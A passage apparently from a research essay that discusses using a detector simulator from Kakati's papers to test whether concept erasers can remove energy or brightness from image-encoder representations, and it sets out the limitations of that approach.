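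*Shared Is Not Enough* (Kakati, 2026) introduced the simulator and defined the two shape numbers to be independent of energy, so that a probe for shape couldn't succeed by reading intensity. It also redrew the shapes in an image, holding the positions, energies and random sampling fixed, and measured how far the embedding moved. This distance did not reliably indicate how well a probe could read shape. Two training methods gave similar movement but clearly different probe scores, so neither the edit nor the probe can replace the other.

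Known factors can expose failures that other measures miss. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati trained ten small encoders and repeatedly fitted ridge regressions to predict the three factors from their representations. In nine of the ten, all three factors suddenly became harder to predict partway through training, even though the training loss and most of the eleven label-free measures kept improving. Kakati also used the kind of baseline that a test of brightness needs, predicting the factors directly from simple properties of each image, including the total intensity of each layer.

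Neither paper tests an eraser, but the simulator suits the purpose. Suppose e is the logarithm of energy and s is one of the shape numbers, both scaled to a variance of 1. An investigator could define the target as

y = 0.8e + 0.6s,

which has a correlation of 0.8 with e. After erasing e, no linear probe for y should have an R² above 0.36, and how close it comes should depend on how well the encoder represents s, which a separate probe can measure. The investigator could then generate new images with the correlation at zero or reversed, or change the energy of one image and leave s alone.

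This simulator is an imperfect model of brightness. Energy affects how deep in the detector the pattern peaks and how broad it is, as well as its intensity. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, energy varies by only a factor of two, or about 0.75 magnitudes, far less than the range of brightness in a typical galaxy survey. Each layer also has the same number of random points whatever the energy, so faint images lack the extra noise that can reveal that a galaxy is faint.

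Success on simulated images would show that an eraser works on correlations the investigator chose. Natural images may have others, from camera settings, selection or subject matter, that nobody thought to simulate. Kakati's encoders were also small, with about 0.7 million parameters, and were trained only on simulated images. A large encoder trained on photographs or images of galaxies could store brightness quite differently, and simulated images might be too unlike its training images to show how. Failure would be more informative, because an eraser that can't remove a known factor from simple images is unlikely to remove brightness from real ones.
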